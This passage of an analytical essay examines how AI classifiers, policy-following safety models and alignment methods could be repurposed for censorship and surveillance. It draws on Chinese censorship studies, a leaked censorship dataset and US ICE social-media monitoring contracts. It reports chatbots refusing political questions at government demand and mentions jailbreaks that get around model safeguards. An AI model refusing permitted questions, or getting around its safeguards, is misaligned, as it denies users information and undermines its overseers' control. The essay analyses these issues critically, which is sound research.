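Later work casts doubt on how much such scores add. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined six scores that predict which trained model will do best on a new image task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best score averaged 0.57, while a fixed list of models, ordered mostly by size and used for every task, averaged 0.91. The largest model came first on eight of ten datasets, and the researchers report that in earlier experiments on language tasks, too, the same model always won. If the same is true of repressive tasks, a censor might do better to download the strongest general model than to look for one trained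 on a similar task.

These scores are also hard to use for forecasting misuse. Computing one for a repressive task requires labelled examples of that task, so the maker of a complaint detector would have to collect posts by dissidents and mark which were critical. That dataset might help a censor more than the detector would. The score would also not measure whether the ministry can force a platform to hand over its posts, whether it can identify the writers, or what it will do to them.

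### When the task is a written instruction

Changing the task of the 2019 complaint classifier meant labelling new posts and training it again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, use and modify, instead takes a written policy and a piece of content, and judges the content by the policy. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. A ministry could write a policy about insults to the minister. The tool computes B(p, x), where p is the policy and x is the post, so repurposing it means changing p.

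Other systems have the same design. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a safety model whose decisions must follow whatever policy the user supplies at the time, rather than the fixed labels of an older classifier. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a customer switch categories of unsafe content on and off with every request and set the detector's sensitivity. One of its example categories is "political". Policies are also easy to share because they are only text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A government could send its own policies to regional police forces in the same way.

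Writing a good policy still takes some skill. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to short definitions roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised the models' F1 scores by up to 25%. A ministry would need rules for satire, quotations and ordinary grumbling. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

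The cost is unlikely to stop a government. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run one commercial model on 4,000 posts, and up to $63 to run another. At those rates, a million posts would cost about $12,000 to $16,000. The best downloadable model they tested did nearly as well and processed 49 posts with images a minute, so the same setup would take about two weeks to process a million. The ministry could run it on its own computers, where no company could cut off its access.

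Some narrow models remain hard to repurpose. Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, which Meta specialised for AI safety. Its F1 score on the random posts was only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. Specialised training seems to have made it worse at following someone else's rules. This is a single case, but it suggests that how much two tasks differ technically still matters for some products.

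The reduction test now gives nearly the same result every time it is applied to a general model, because almost any harmful text-sorting task reduces to sorting text by written instructions. The test is therefore a weak predictor for these models, as reusable records were for function creep. A new complaint classifier for airlines is also less worrying now, because a ministry that could use it could probably use a general model instead. The test remains more informative about steps that a written instruction cannot supply, such as getting access to private messages or the names behind accounts.

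### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

Developers use alignment methods to make AI models behave as people intend, for example by refusing to help build a bomb. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that these methods work just as well for a censor. The paper covers the main stages at which a developer can shape a model. It won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *Paper Alert* (2026) from LMU, the authors' university in Munich.

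| Stage | Ordinary purpose | Censor's purpose | What the censor needs | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove adult sites and personal details | Remove an event or a viewpoint | The whole training process, great computing power and expertise | Fundamental: the model never learns the material |
| Alignment after training | Teach the model to refuse dangerous requests | Teach it to refuse political questions | The model's weights (its learned numbers), with moderate to high computing power and expertise | Persistent, but further training or clever prompts can undo it |
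| Controls during use | Block harmful answers with hidden instructions and safety classifiers | Block criticism with the same tools | Access to the running system, and often little else | Superficial, but quick to change |

The paper gives real examples from each stage. Chinese companies filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

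The effects can also spread without anyone repurposing a tool. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the available training text. A developer who looked only for malicious customers would miss this kind of censorship.

By the reduction test, several of these pairs, such as content moderation and censorship, are almost the same task, and improvements in accuracy help both uses. But many alignment methods control what a chatbot tells its users, whereas the ministry in the earlier examples wants to find people. Hiding the Tiananmen Square massacre from a student is censorship, but it does not in itself punish or deter a dissident. Safety classifiers are the clearest link between alignment methods and finding people, because a government can run them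 on citizens' posts as easily as on a chatbot's answers.

The examples show that alignment methods can serve censorship and that some governments already require this. They are weaker evidence about what alignment research has added to censors' abilities. Censors used keyword lists long before language models existed, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the objection that a government can simply ban a model it dislikes. To show that a particular line of research made censorship worse, someone would need to compare what censors could do before and after adopting it.

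Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They point to reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, and to the help that models without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. They also expect alignment to become more important as AI systems act with less human supervision. They call for more openness about how companies align their models, tests for censorship that don't need the company's cooperation, competition between many models, and more serious discussion of misuse in research papers.

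A stronger argument for a halt is that people in repressive countries can use jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to reach forbidden information, much as they use private networks to get around internet censorship. Better safeguards would block them as well as criminals. Ball and Hackemann's case for continuing therefore depends on the judgement that weak alignment would do more harm overall. That judgement seems reasonable for bomb-making instructions, but it is less obvious that it holds for every improvement in control.

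### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that studying a model alone cannot settle most questions about misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. A model asked to write it has no access to the link or attachment, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.

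The reduction test makes this argument more precise. Steps g and h happen outside the model. If an airline and a ministry send B the same text, B must treat them the same way, however well its developer trained it, because nothing in the input distinguishes them.

The argument that two tasks are the same is weaker when the input reveals the purpose. A model that reads written policies might be told to flag insults to the president for the police. Its developer could train it to refuse, but the user could ask for "negative posts about the organisation" instead, so refusals would mainly stop careless or candid users. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to train the refusals away.

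Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe goes further, arguing that intervening in the model sometimes makes sense, as does intervening in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Some repressive tools would support this view. A model trained to pick out members of a persecuted minority in street camera footage would have so few innocent uses that its developer could predict serious harm without knowing who the customer was.

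Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also allows for predictions about tasks. They recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Using this approach, they and other researchers found that open models add little risk by helping to find security flaws in software, but substantial risk by making sexual images of people without their consent. So some capabilities are more worrying than others even before we know who will use them, provided the comparison includes the tools those users already have.

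Task-based prediction is therefore most useful for showing that an ordinary capability cannot do a repressive task or would do it badly. For example, a crowd count alone will never name a protester, and a complaint detector trained on food and drink will do badly on another subject. The method is much less useful for predicting that a capability will be used for repression, because most people who run a text classifier have no interest in using it that way. Developers may also have little reason to look for harmful uses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that demonstrates a harmful use it cannot prevent would be releasing the model despite knowing about that use, and they recommend that outsiders with better incentives do the testing.

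They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards than to prevent request by request, because an investigator can examine an account's full history. A hosting company would learn little from a single post about a ministry, but it would have good reason to ask questions if an account submitted a million posts naming the same ministry, together with a policy on insults to officials. The company might still find that the customer was the ministry's press office, and it would not know whether the office passed the results to the police.

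## What repressive states look for in complaints

Even a very repressive state can't punish everyone who complains about a ministry, and it may want some complaints to continue, so its police might have no use for most of them. How much a complaint detector helps with repression therefore depends on whether the state is looking for complaints. Much of the evidence comes from China, where censors delete posts after publication, leaving a record of what they object to.

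### Criticism and crowds

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested two theories about which posts China's censors remove. The "state critique" theory is that they remove posts that criticize the state, its leaders or its policies. The "collective action potential" theory is that they remove posts that might help people act together outside the government's control, whether the posts attack the state or praise it. A complaint detector would be far more useful to the censors if the state critique theory were right.

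The three political scientists wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall. They deleted 24% on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16% or 17% on the others, so a post's topic alone explained little about whether it was deleted.

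The timing of posts explained much more about which ones were deleted. King and colleagues found 87 bursts of discussion and traced each one to an event. They counted an event as having collective action potential if it involved a protest or organised crowd offline, concerned someone who had organised one before, or touched on nationalist feeling that had led to protests. During bursts about these events, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policy it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower.

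Censors deleted posts that criticised the state at almost the same rate as posts that supported it. In discussions of three collective action events, they deleted about 80% of both kinds. In discussions of three policy subjects, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of both. They left up a post that called the government of Yulin "shameless with greed". They removed a post that praised the state's compensation for demolished homes, because it discussed bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about demolition.

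Many Chinese sites hold some posts for review before publication, and these data left out any that were rejected. To cover those posts too, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 sites, wrote 1,200 posts by hand, and randomly chose which account would submit which kind of post. Writing about a collective action event instead of another current event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Supporting or opposing the government had no clear effect, and neither did writing about corruption, a protest that took place only online, or a march in Hong Kong.

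The experiment also showed that the censors' software contributed little at the time. Two-thirds of the sites held some posts automatically, mostly by matching keywords, but these filters were poor at identifying posts about collective action. They even caught slightly more posts that supported the government, apparently because people who praise an anti-corruption policy also use the word "corruption". Human censors corrected the mistakes. When King and colleagues set up their own social media site, they were advised to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

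*Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) describes a classifier that was significantly better than non-experts at predicting which posts censors would remove from the Chinese platform Weibo. Trained censors would be a harder comparison, but the result means that software can learn at least part of the censors' rule from examples of their decisions.

The table uses an invented dispute over unpaid wages to show how much this rule differs from detecting complaints. The last column applies the findings of King and colleagues.

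| Label | Example | Would a complaint detector flag it? | Likely response of Chinese censors in 2011–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "The officials in this city are shameless" | Probably not | Leave it |
| Grievance | "My factory hasn't paid me since March" | Yes | Leave it, unless workers are already protesting |
| Call to gather | "Everyone to the labour bureau at nine tomorrow" | No | Delete it |
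| Organiser | "Good luck to Wu, who led last year's march" | No | Delete it if Wu is in the news |

The detector would flag the post that censors usually tolerated and miss the two that worried them most. It would still catch some posts they wanted to remove. In 2011, people complained angrily about children in Jiangsu with lead poisoning from battery factories, and about hospitals that withheld the test results. Censors deleted these complaints heavily after villagers gathered at a factory to demand answers. The detector would have found them, but mixed in with complaints about food prices, which censors mostly left alone.

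### Doubts about the Chinese finding

The government had asked for some of the criticism that censors tolerated. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to comment on proposed policies. Leaving up a critical reply to a consultation is weaker evidence of tolerance than leaving up uninvited criticism. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, they concluded that the original claim should be more cautious. Other scholars put more weight on content. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes one who found that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

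King and colleagues found exceptions themselves. Censors removed pornography and criticism of the censors all the time, whether or not a crowd was involved. A larger limitation is that the study did not cover arrests, threats or the self-censorship that follows from them, which the researchers thought were probably its most important omissions. A state could leave a critical post online and still threaten or arrest the person who wrote it.

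The evidence is also more than a decade old. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the exiled Hong Kong politician Nathan Law recounts that officials suppressed the subject on Chinese platforms. One WeChat user reported that a private joke about immortality never reached the colleague it was meant for. The joke had no obvious connection with a protest. A possible reason for such cases, given in Yang's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, is that extending censorship beyond clear political threats makes people see it as normal.

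The 2011 and 2013 results are still good evidence that criticism alone did not usually lead to deletion at the time. They don't justify assuming that a critic is safe in China now, and they never covered the police.

### Why an autocrat wants to hear complaints

Leaders who can't lose an election have fewer ways to learn that a local official is corrupt or incompetent, and the official has good reason to hide it. King and colleagues think that China's leaders use online criticism to identify and replace officials who are failing to keep people content. They also cite the political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who argues that regimes collapse when people stop bringing grievances to the state, which is a sign that they no longer see it as legitimate.

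Chinese governments collect large numbers of grievances. Liang (2024) studied 238,835 claims on the largest national petition website and 793,119 on a local one in Wuhan. Officials were more responsive to complaints than to other messages, even when they posed no direct threat to stability. According to *Online Political Participation in China* (2019), a local government's response depends on how much pressure a complaint creates and how much the problem would cost to fix. Responding this way lets the state protect its legitimacy without relying on censorship.

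Many cities also run a telephone hotline, 12345, for non-emergency problems. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes how Beijing uses AI to find patterns in the calls by theme, place and time. One pattern was complaints about a shortage of charging points for electric bicycles, which the city then targeted in its "One Issue per Month" programme. CGTN has an interest in making the system look good, but the use it describes is plausible and ordinary. The system monitors bureaucrats more closely than anyone else. Wenzhao Li, who studies public administration at Renmin University in Beijing, gives a more political account than CGTN, in which higher officials use the complaint data to stop agencies passing problems to one another and to enforce political compliance.

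A developer who sold complaint detection to a Chinese city would therefore probably be helping it repair pavements and discipline officials. This would strengthen the government, and some people might object to the sale for that reason, but it isn't repression.

### When officials turn to the complainant

Some hotlines have begun to classify callers as well as their problems. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens' Emotions* reports on a call centre that sorted thousands of complaints by the caller's mood. Among nearly 800 complaints about shared bicycles, it classed one caller as "out of control". The centre's researchers said paying more attention to irritated and out-of-control callers could help the government prevent "terrible incidents". In another city, a researcher who interviewed hotline operators for Sixth Tone found that a special taskforce handled calls that might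 threaten the social order. A veteran operator there remembered a first call from someone threatening suicide who said their salary hadn't been paid.

A worker in that position needs help, and a taskforce might provide it. An official who wanted to prevent a strike could also use the same list of angry people with unpaid wages. Neither report shows that this happened. Still, a vendor could notice the change in the specification, because a city doesn't need to score each caller's emotions to decide where to put bicycle racks.

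There is little direct evidence of officials using complaint records against the people who complained. *Man receives over 450 threatening phone calls after reporting crime* (Zha, 2015) describes how Song Jinwang gave his real name when he reported an auxiliary police officer in Tangshan for using a forged number plate. Song said the officer had made more than 450 threatening calls to him by noon the next day. The police denied leaking Song's details, but they detained the officer for 15 days and dismissed the head of his squad. If Song was right about the leak, an individual officer abused the record and the state punished him for it, so the case doesn't show a policy of repression.

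In other cases, officials acted against people with a grievance, but not by searching complaint records. One of the protests in the 2014 experiment began in the village of Panxu, where residents said that officials had paid too little for farmland taken to build a golf course. Their representatives were detained after asking the authorities for compensation. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts a 2022 case in Henan, where customers of several rural banks wanted to travel to protest about their frozen savings. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red. The health code was a phone-based pass for controlling covid, so this is a clear example of repurposing. The officials needed to know who the depositors were and have a way to keep them at home, so a program that detected discontent in their posts would not have helped.

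### The leaked instructions

A dataset that TechCrunch described in March 2025 seems to contradict the idea that grievances matter only when crowds form. It contains the 133,000 examples mentioned earlier and plainly worded instructions for a language model. The instructions give the highest priority to sensitive topics in politics, social life and military affairs, including pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. An ordinary complaint detector would find many posts on these subjects. Censors would probably have left a worker's post about unpaid wages alone in 2011, but a model following these instructions could now flag it at once.

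One explanation is that censors still aim to prevent protests but now flag posts earlier. TechCrunch notes that these topics sometimes lead to protests, as pollution did in the city of Shifang in 2012. A censor who once had to wait for a burst of posts might now use a model to watch for the grievances that tend to come before one. This doesn't explain why the instructions also target political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders. One example in the file uses the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" to comment on how power fades. Such posts seem unlikely to lead to protests, so the system may have been looking for criticism as well.

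A security researcher found the file in an unprotected database on a server belonging to the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu rents server space to all kinds of customers and may have had nothing to do with the file. The newest entries date from December 2024. The file's stated purpose is "public opinion work". Michael Caster of the rights group Article 19 said this phrase usually refers to censorship and propaganda under China's internet regulator. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, called the file clear evidence that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression.

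The file gives fairly good support to that claim about what repressive states want, but it doesn't show who built the system, which model it used or whether anyone put it into service. It also doesn't show what happened after the system flagged a post. Someone might have deleted it, written a report on public opinion for an official, or looked up the author. The well-known examples are texts for the model to judge, so the presence of a complaint about rural poverty doesn't prove that the model would have flagged it. The list of priority topics is better evidence of what the system's makers were looking for.

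### Missing data and alarm thresholds

Law argues that repression weakens the tools that states build to carry it out. People who expect punishment censor themselves or write in code, so a model has fewer examples of open dissent to learn from. Scholars call this the authoritarian data problem. A government could add posts from foreign platforms, but Chinese speakers write about politics differently there, and in academic simulations the extra data did not make up for the loss. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect their coded phrases.

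The argument is strongest for slang and new slogans. It is weaker for grievances, because a government that runs a complaint hotline invites people to describe them in plain words and often to leave a phone number. As it answers the complaints, it also collects training examples already sorted by subject and place. Most of these concern things like bicycles, and a model trained on them would probably still miss a careful dissident, but it might be quite good at recognising when people in a village are angry.

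Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system that scores people or posts for risk needs a cut-off above which it raises an alarm. With a low cut-off, the state harasses many harmless people and provokes a backlash, while a high one lets real opponents go unnoticed. They argue that better software can't remove this choice, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. They describe China's covid controls as an example of "threshold whiplash", because officials enforced strict rules for nearly three years and then abandoned most of them within weeks of mass protests.

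Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no detector can escape the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. How much it restrains a government is less certain. The covid rules collapsed because of economic strain and public anger at lockdowns, so they are weak evidence of the harm a badly chosen cut-off does by itself. Mistakes also do a government much less harm in censorship than in quarantine. The censors in 2011 deleted most of the posts that supported the government during a protest, apparently without much trouble. They also kept false alarms down by concentrating on bursts of posts, when a large share concerned the event they wanted to suppress. Many governments may need only what Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does well, which is identifying people the state already knows and sorting leads for human staff.

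### Which labels come closest

In China, the label most likely to be used for repression is probably one that identifies an organiser. The central government supported environmental campaigner Chen Fei's lottery to fund local environmental protection, yet censors removed every post backing him on a local website, likely because he had a record of bringing people together. Labels for calls to gather are nearly as likely to be used this way. Labels for grievances come next, and their risk depends on how many people share the grievance and where those people live. The risk seems to have been lowest in 2011 for labels marking criticism that isn't tied to any event, though the leaked instructions suggest that it may have grown since.

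This order makes some ordinary capabilities more worrying than complaint detection. Beijing's hotline groups complaints by theme, place and time to find where bicycles need chargers, and companies watch for sudden rises in posts about a product. King and colleagues used much the same method to find the bursts of posts that censors cared about, and they believe the censors work similarly. A tool that detects that complaints about land in one county have tripled since Monday is closer to what Chinese censors do than one that labels a single post as a complaint.

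The order also depends on which level of government receives the complaint. The central government may welcome a complaint about a county official that the official wants to suppress. Superiors judge local officials partly by their success in preventing protests and petitions, so a grievance is more likely to lead to repression in a county office than in Beijing. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy it, and censors were much more likely to delete the rumour from local websites than from national ones. A vendor therefore needs to know which level of the Chinese government its customer belongs to.

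Other regimes use different criteria. In Moscow in 2019, the metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin. A theory based on Chinese censorship would not have predicted the state's interest in him, because he had been demonstrating alone. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Russia had violated his privacy. Rulers may also differ in how much they need complaints. According to an economic theory that King and colleagues cite, dictators with few natural resources allow freer media because they depend more on a competent bureaucracy. If that is right, an oil-rich ruler has less reason to tolerate grievances and might treat the grievance itself as the offence. In Iran, the authorities installed street cameras with AI to find women who weren't covering their hair, whether or not the women had complained about anything.

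## Monitoring products sold to police and immigration agencies

Studies of Chinese censorship describe what a government looks for but reveal little about the companies that supply its tools. In the United States, police and immigration agencies publish many of their requests and contracts. Outsiders can use these records to compare what a company offered with what its buyer wanted, and to check how much of what the buyer wanted the company could have known before the sale.

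### Geofeedia and the protest map

Geofeedia, a Chicago start-up, sold software that put public social media posts on a map. Customers drew a boundary around a place to see what people inside it were posting. Newsrooms used the software to find witnesses, and companies used it for marketing and to protect their buildings. Police could monitor a protest the same way, by drawing a boundary around it.

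In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published documents about Geofeedia that it had obtained from Californian police forces through public records requests. Geofeedia sold subscriptions and told police it had more than 500 law enforcement and public safety customers. A salesperson wrote that the company had covered the protests over the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, "with great success". Geofeedia also circulated a case study about the unrest in Baltimore after Freddie Gray died in police custody in 2015. Officers there had run photos from social media through face recognition software, found people with outstanding warrants, and arrested them directly from the crowd.

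The police chose to look for people with warrants at protests, which gave anyone with an old warrant, perhaps for something minor, a reason to stay away. The individual arrests were not necessarily repressive, since a warrant can concern a real crime.

Geofeedia depended on data feeds from social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram cut off its access in September 2016, after the ACLU told them its findings, and Twitter did the same in October. Geofeedia laid off about half its staff in November. Twitter already had a rule against using its data for surveillance, but Geofeedia kept its access until the ACLU's findings became public. Facebook added an explicit ban in March 2017.

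Geofeedia advertised its product to police for use against protesters, so it didn't need to predict that use. The ACLU found marketing material that listed unions and activist groups as "overt threats". The platforms had opened their feeds to developers for ordinary commercial reasons, so this use was further from their original purpose, but they could have learned about it by reading Geofeedia's sales material.

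### Hootsuite's return to immigration enforcement

Hootsuite, a Vancouver company, sells software for scheduling posts and managing organisations' social media accounts. In 2020 it planned a three-year contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants inside the country. Employees and users objected, and the chief executive at the time cancelled the deal. The first employee to speak out lost her job about a month after doing so, according to Phan Nay's *Hootsuite’s ICE Contract Puts Employees in a Tough Spot* (2026). According to BetaKit's *Hootsuite could receive up to $2.8 million USD for contract*, Hootsuite laid off two employees who had spoken out and declined to explain why, citing the employees' privacy.

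Hootsuite bought Talkwalker, a social listening tool for brands, in 2024. That summer the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), began buying Hootsuite's services through the contractor Seneca Strategic Partners.

Journalists have published different sums for this work, mainly because they were measuring different things. According to BetaKit, the department had committed US$1.1 million by January 2026 and spent a little over US$454,000 of it. The contract could be worth nearly US$2.8 million if the department extended it to 2029. Phan Nay's figure of US$1 million is probably the same commitment, rounded down. Phan Nay also writes that ICE paid an extra US$700,000 for Talkwalker in September 2025. If this was part of the same contract, it must have been a commitment rather than a payment, since the department had spent less than that in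 total. The US$1.1 million would then already include it.

The two accounts also disagree about the customer, which Phan Nay identifies as ICE and BetaKit as CBP. Both credit the story to the newspaper Business in Vancouver and name Seneca, so they are almost certainly describing one contract, but they leave it unclear which agency's staff were using Talkwalker. ICE was clearly a customer by October 2026, when *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) described a new Hootsuite contract with the agency covering AI-powered monitoring, visual recognition and analysis of historical data.

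All three features have ordinary uses. A drinks company might use visual recognition to find photos of its cans in posts that don't mention its name, and search old posts to compare this summer's campaign with last summer's. An immigration agency could use the same features to measure its recruitment advertisements or to find photos of its agents.

Hootsuite's terms of service forbid customers to use its products for law enforcement, surveillance or tracking. Chief executive Irina Novoselsky has said that the company will keep working with ICE as long as the agency does not break those terms by using the company's software to track or surveil people. The department's privacy policy gives this position some support, since it describes using Hootsuite to run official accounts, including ICE's on Facebook, X and LinkedIn. ICE was also running a large publicity campaign, with viral videos of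 arrests, at about the time of the Talkwalker purchase. No public evidence shows that anyone used Hootsuite's software to find or punish a critic.

The defence is weaker as a prediction of how the product will be used. A press officer who wants to know how people reacted to a recruitment video would search for posts about ICE and sort them by sentiment. An investigator looking for critics could run the same search, so Hootsuite could not tell the two apart from the query alone. The ban on law enforcement use is also difficult to apply to a law enforcement agency, because whether a search breaks the ban depends on which office reads the results and what that office does next. Hootsuite told BetaKit that it does not comment on customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever checked what ICE searches for.

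Hootsuite must have known about the risk in 2024, because the 2020 dispute had been about the same agency. Common Dreams' *How ICE and Other DHS Agencies Mine Social Media* (2019) had also described how Homeland Security watched the online organising of protests, after large demonstrations against separating migrant families. Joel Bakan, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, told Phan Nay that companies had less to lose by taking the contract than they did in 2020. Growing technology companies were then competing for staff and wanted to look socially responsible, but by 2026 they were laying people off. If Bakan is right, a better forecast of misuse would probably have made little difference to Hootsuite's decision.

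### A request for "negative references"

ICE had been telling companies what it wanted from social media monitoring since at least February 2020, when it published *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020). The request came from its Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by ICE employees and handles threats against them. ICE wrote that threats to its leaders, staff and buildings had increased, mostly from online posts, and that these had led to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. It wanted a contractor to monitor social media in real time and send a report by 11 a.m. every day.

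A later ICE statement of objectives, nearly identical to the 2020 one, describes the work in detail, and much of it reads like marketing copy.

| What ICE asked for | Would a marketing department want it? |
|---|---|
| Posts rated positive, neutral or negative, by time of day, week or month | Yes |
| The total number of "negative references to ICE" | Yes, with its own name |
| Daily totals of posts, broken down by platform | Yes |
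| Links between one person's accounts on different platforms | Sometimes, to recognise a customer |
| A location more precise than the one attached to a post | Rarely |
| The writer's legal name, address, Social Security number and vehicle registration | No |
| Face recognition to identify the writer from a photograph | No |
| A psychological profile and signs of a "proclivity for violence" | No |

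A company that protects executives might ask for some of the last three items after a death threat. ICE also tied most of its identification requirements to threats. It asked only for a total of negative references, so on paper someone who merely criticised the agency would be counted but not identified.

ICE's wording could allow contractors to identify individual critics as well as count negative posts. ICE told contractors to look for signs such as "empathy or affiliation" with a group that has violent tendencies, and to identify people whose language had "reached a level of concern". It also wanted to know about anything that might disrupt its operations at a given place. A post telling neighbours to gather outside an ICE office could meet that description without threatening anyone, and Chinese censors treat such posts as more serious than criticism. Contractors also have to find negative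 posts to count them, so looking up the people who wrote them would take little extra work.

Some of the requirements were probably impossible for any contractor to meet. ICE wanted contractors to find out which websites a person had visited before making a threat and to recover deleted messages, but it forbade them to enter restricted sources or get around access controls. The statement is therefore good evidence of what ICE wanted but weaker evidence of what it received.

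ICE reused the text for years. Both versions say that threats had increased "over the last two years", although the purchases were more than four years apart. Both also list Vine, a video service that closed in 2017, among the sites to monitor, so parts of the text may be older than either purchase. HigherGov's *Threat Risk & Monitoring Services*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, dates the second request to 26 November 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The Intercept reported on it after Donald Trump returned to office, and noted that monitoring speech in the name of homeland security had support from both parties. Under both presidents, ICE had already used another contractor, Giant Oak, to look for "derogatory" posts about the United States when making immigration decisions.

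On 28 May 2025, ICE finished a new work statement for social media monitoring. A week later, ICE's *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025) invited small businesses to show that they could meet it. The work statement attracted wide attention only on 1 December 2026, when the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published their findings. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings. Contractors could follow posts in real time on platforms including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, track references to ICE, and rate posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency. They could also use face recognition, locate users, look for deleted posts and write psychological profiles.

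*ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE wanted daily summaries of negative references to itself. *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026) adds that contractors were to follow a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. In the earlier versions of the request, ICE asked for sentiment over similar periods without tying it to individual users. If YAC News describes the new wording accurately, ICE had moved from measuring its reputation towards keeping records on particular people.

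### The Amivero order

The 2020 request led to a contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor in Washington. The Intercept put its value at US$5.5 million. HigherGov's *70CMSW20C00000001* gives US$6.03 million, because ICE later extended the work by six months, to 20 September 2025. On 22 September, ICE started a three-year order with Amivero, a small business in Virginia. HigherGov's *47QRCA25DS654-70CMSD25FR0000140* (2025) puts the order's ceiling at US$8,186,089, of which ICE had committed US$3.4 million by October 2025.

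| | Barbaricum | Amivero |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 21 March 2020 | 22 September 2025 |
| Maximum length | 5.5 years | 3 years |
| Ceiling | US$6.03 million | US$8.19 million |
| Ceiling per year | About US$1.1 million | About US$2.7 million |
| Full-time staff | 1.9 to 3.6, from billed hours in 2020–2023 | About 16, estimated |
| Bids received | 3 | 16 |

The new order allows ICE to spend about two and a half times as much each year. Keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. Barbaricum billed for fewer than four for the earlier work, so software or a subcontractor must have covered some of the hours. HigherGov found one undisclosed subcontractor, Echo Analytics Group, in the invoices.

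Amivero's order lists no subcontractors and names no software, and nothing published connects it with Hootsuite or Talkwalker. Talkwalker can rate posts by sentiment, but so can many competing products, and the two contracts have different prime contractors. The evidence does not show that Hootsuite is counting ICE's critics, though readers who see both stories in the same week could easily assume so.

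According to YAC News, a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026 found that ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility coordinated much of the agency's campaign against online critics. The office's contractors write daily reports and compile files on the people they flag, including each person's name, workplace, Social Security number and criminal history where they can find them. These details closely match what ICE requested in its earlier statement of objectives.

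One of the people ICE pursued was Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator. Maxwell reports that two agents approached her in June 2026 while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post identifying the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post and sign the notice. She refused. Homeland Security later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged. The warning might be ordinary police work if she did publish the address, but if she only named him, the agents were discouraging speech about a killing by a public official, which would count as repression under Earl and colleagues' broad definition. No public record shows whether a contractor's report led the agents to her.

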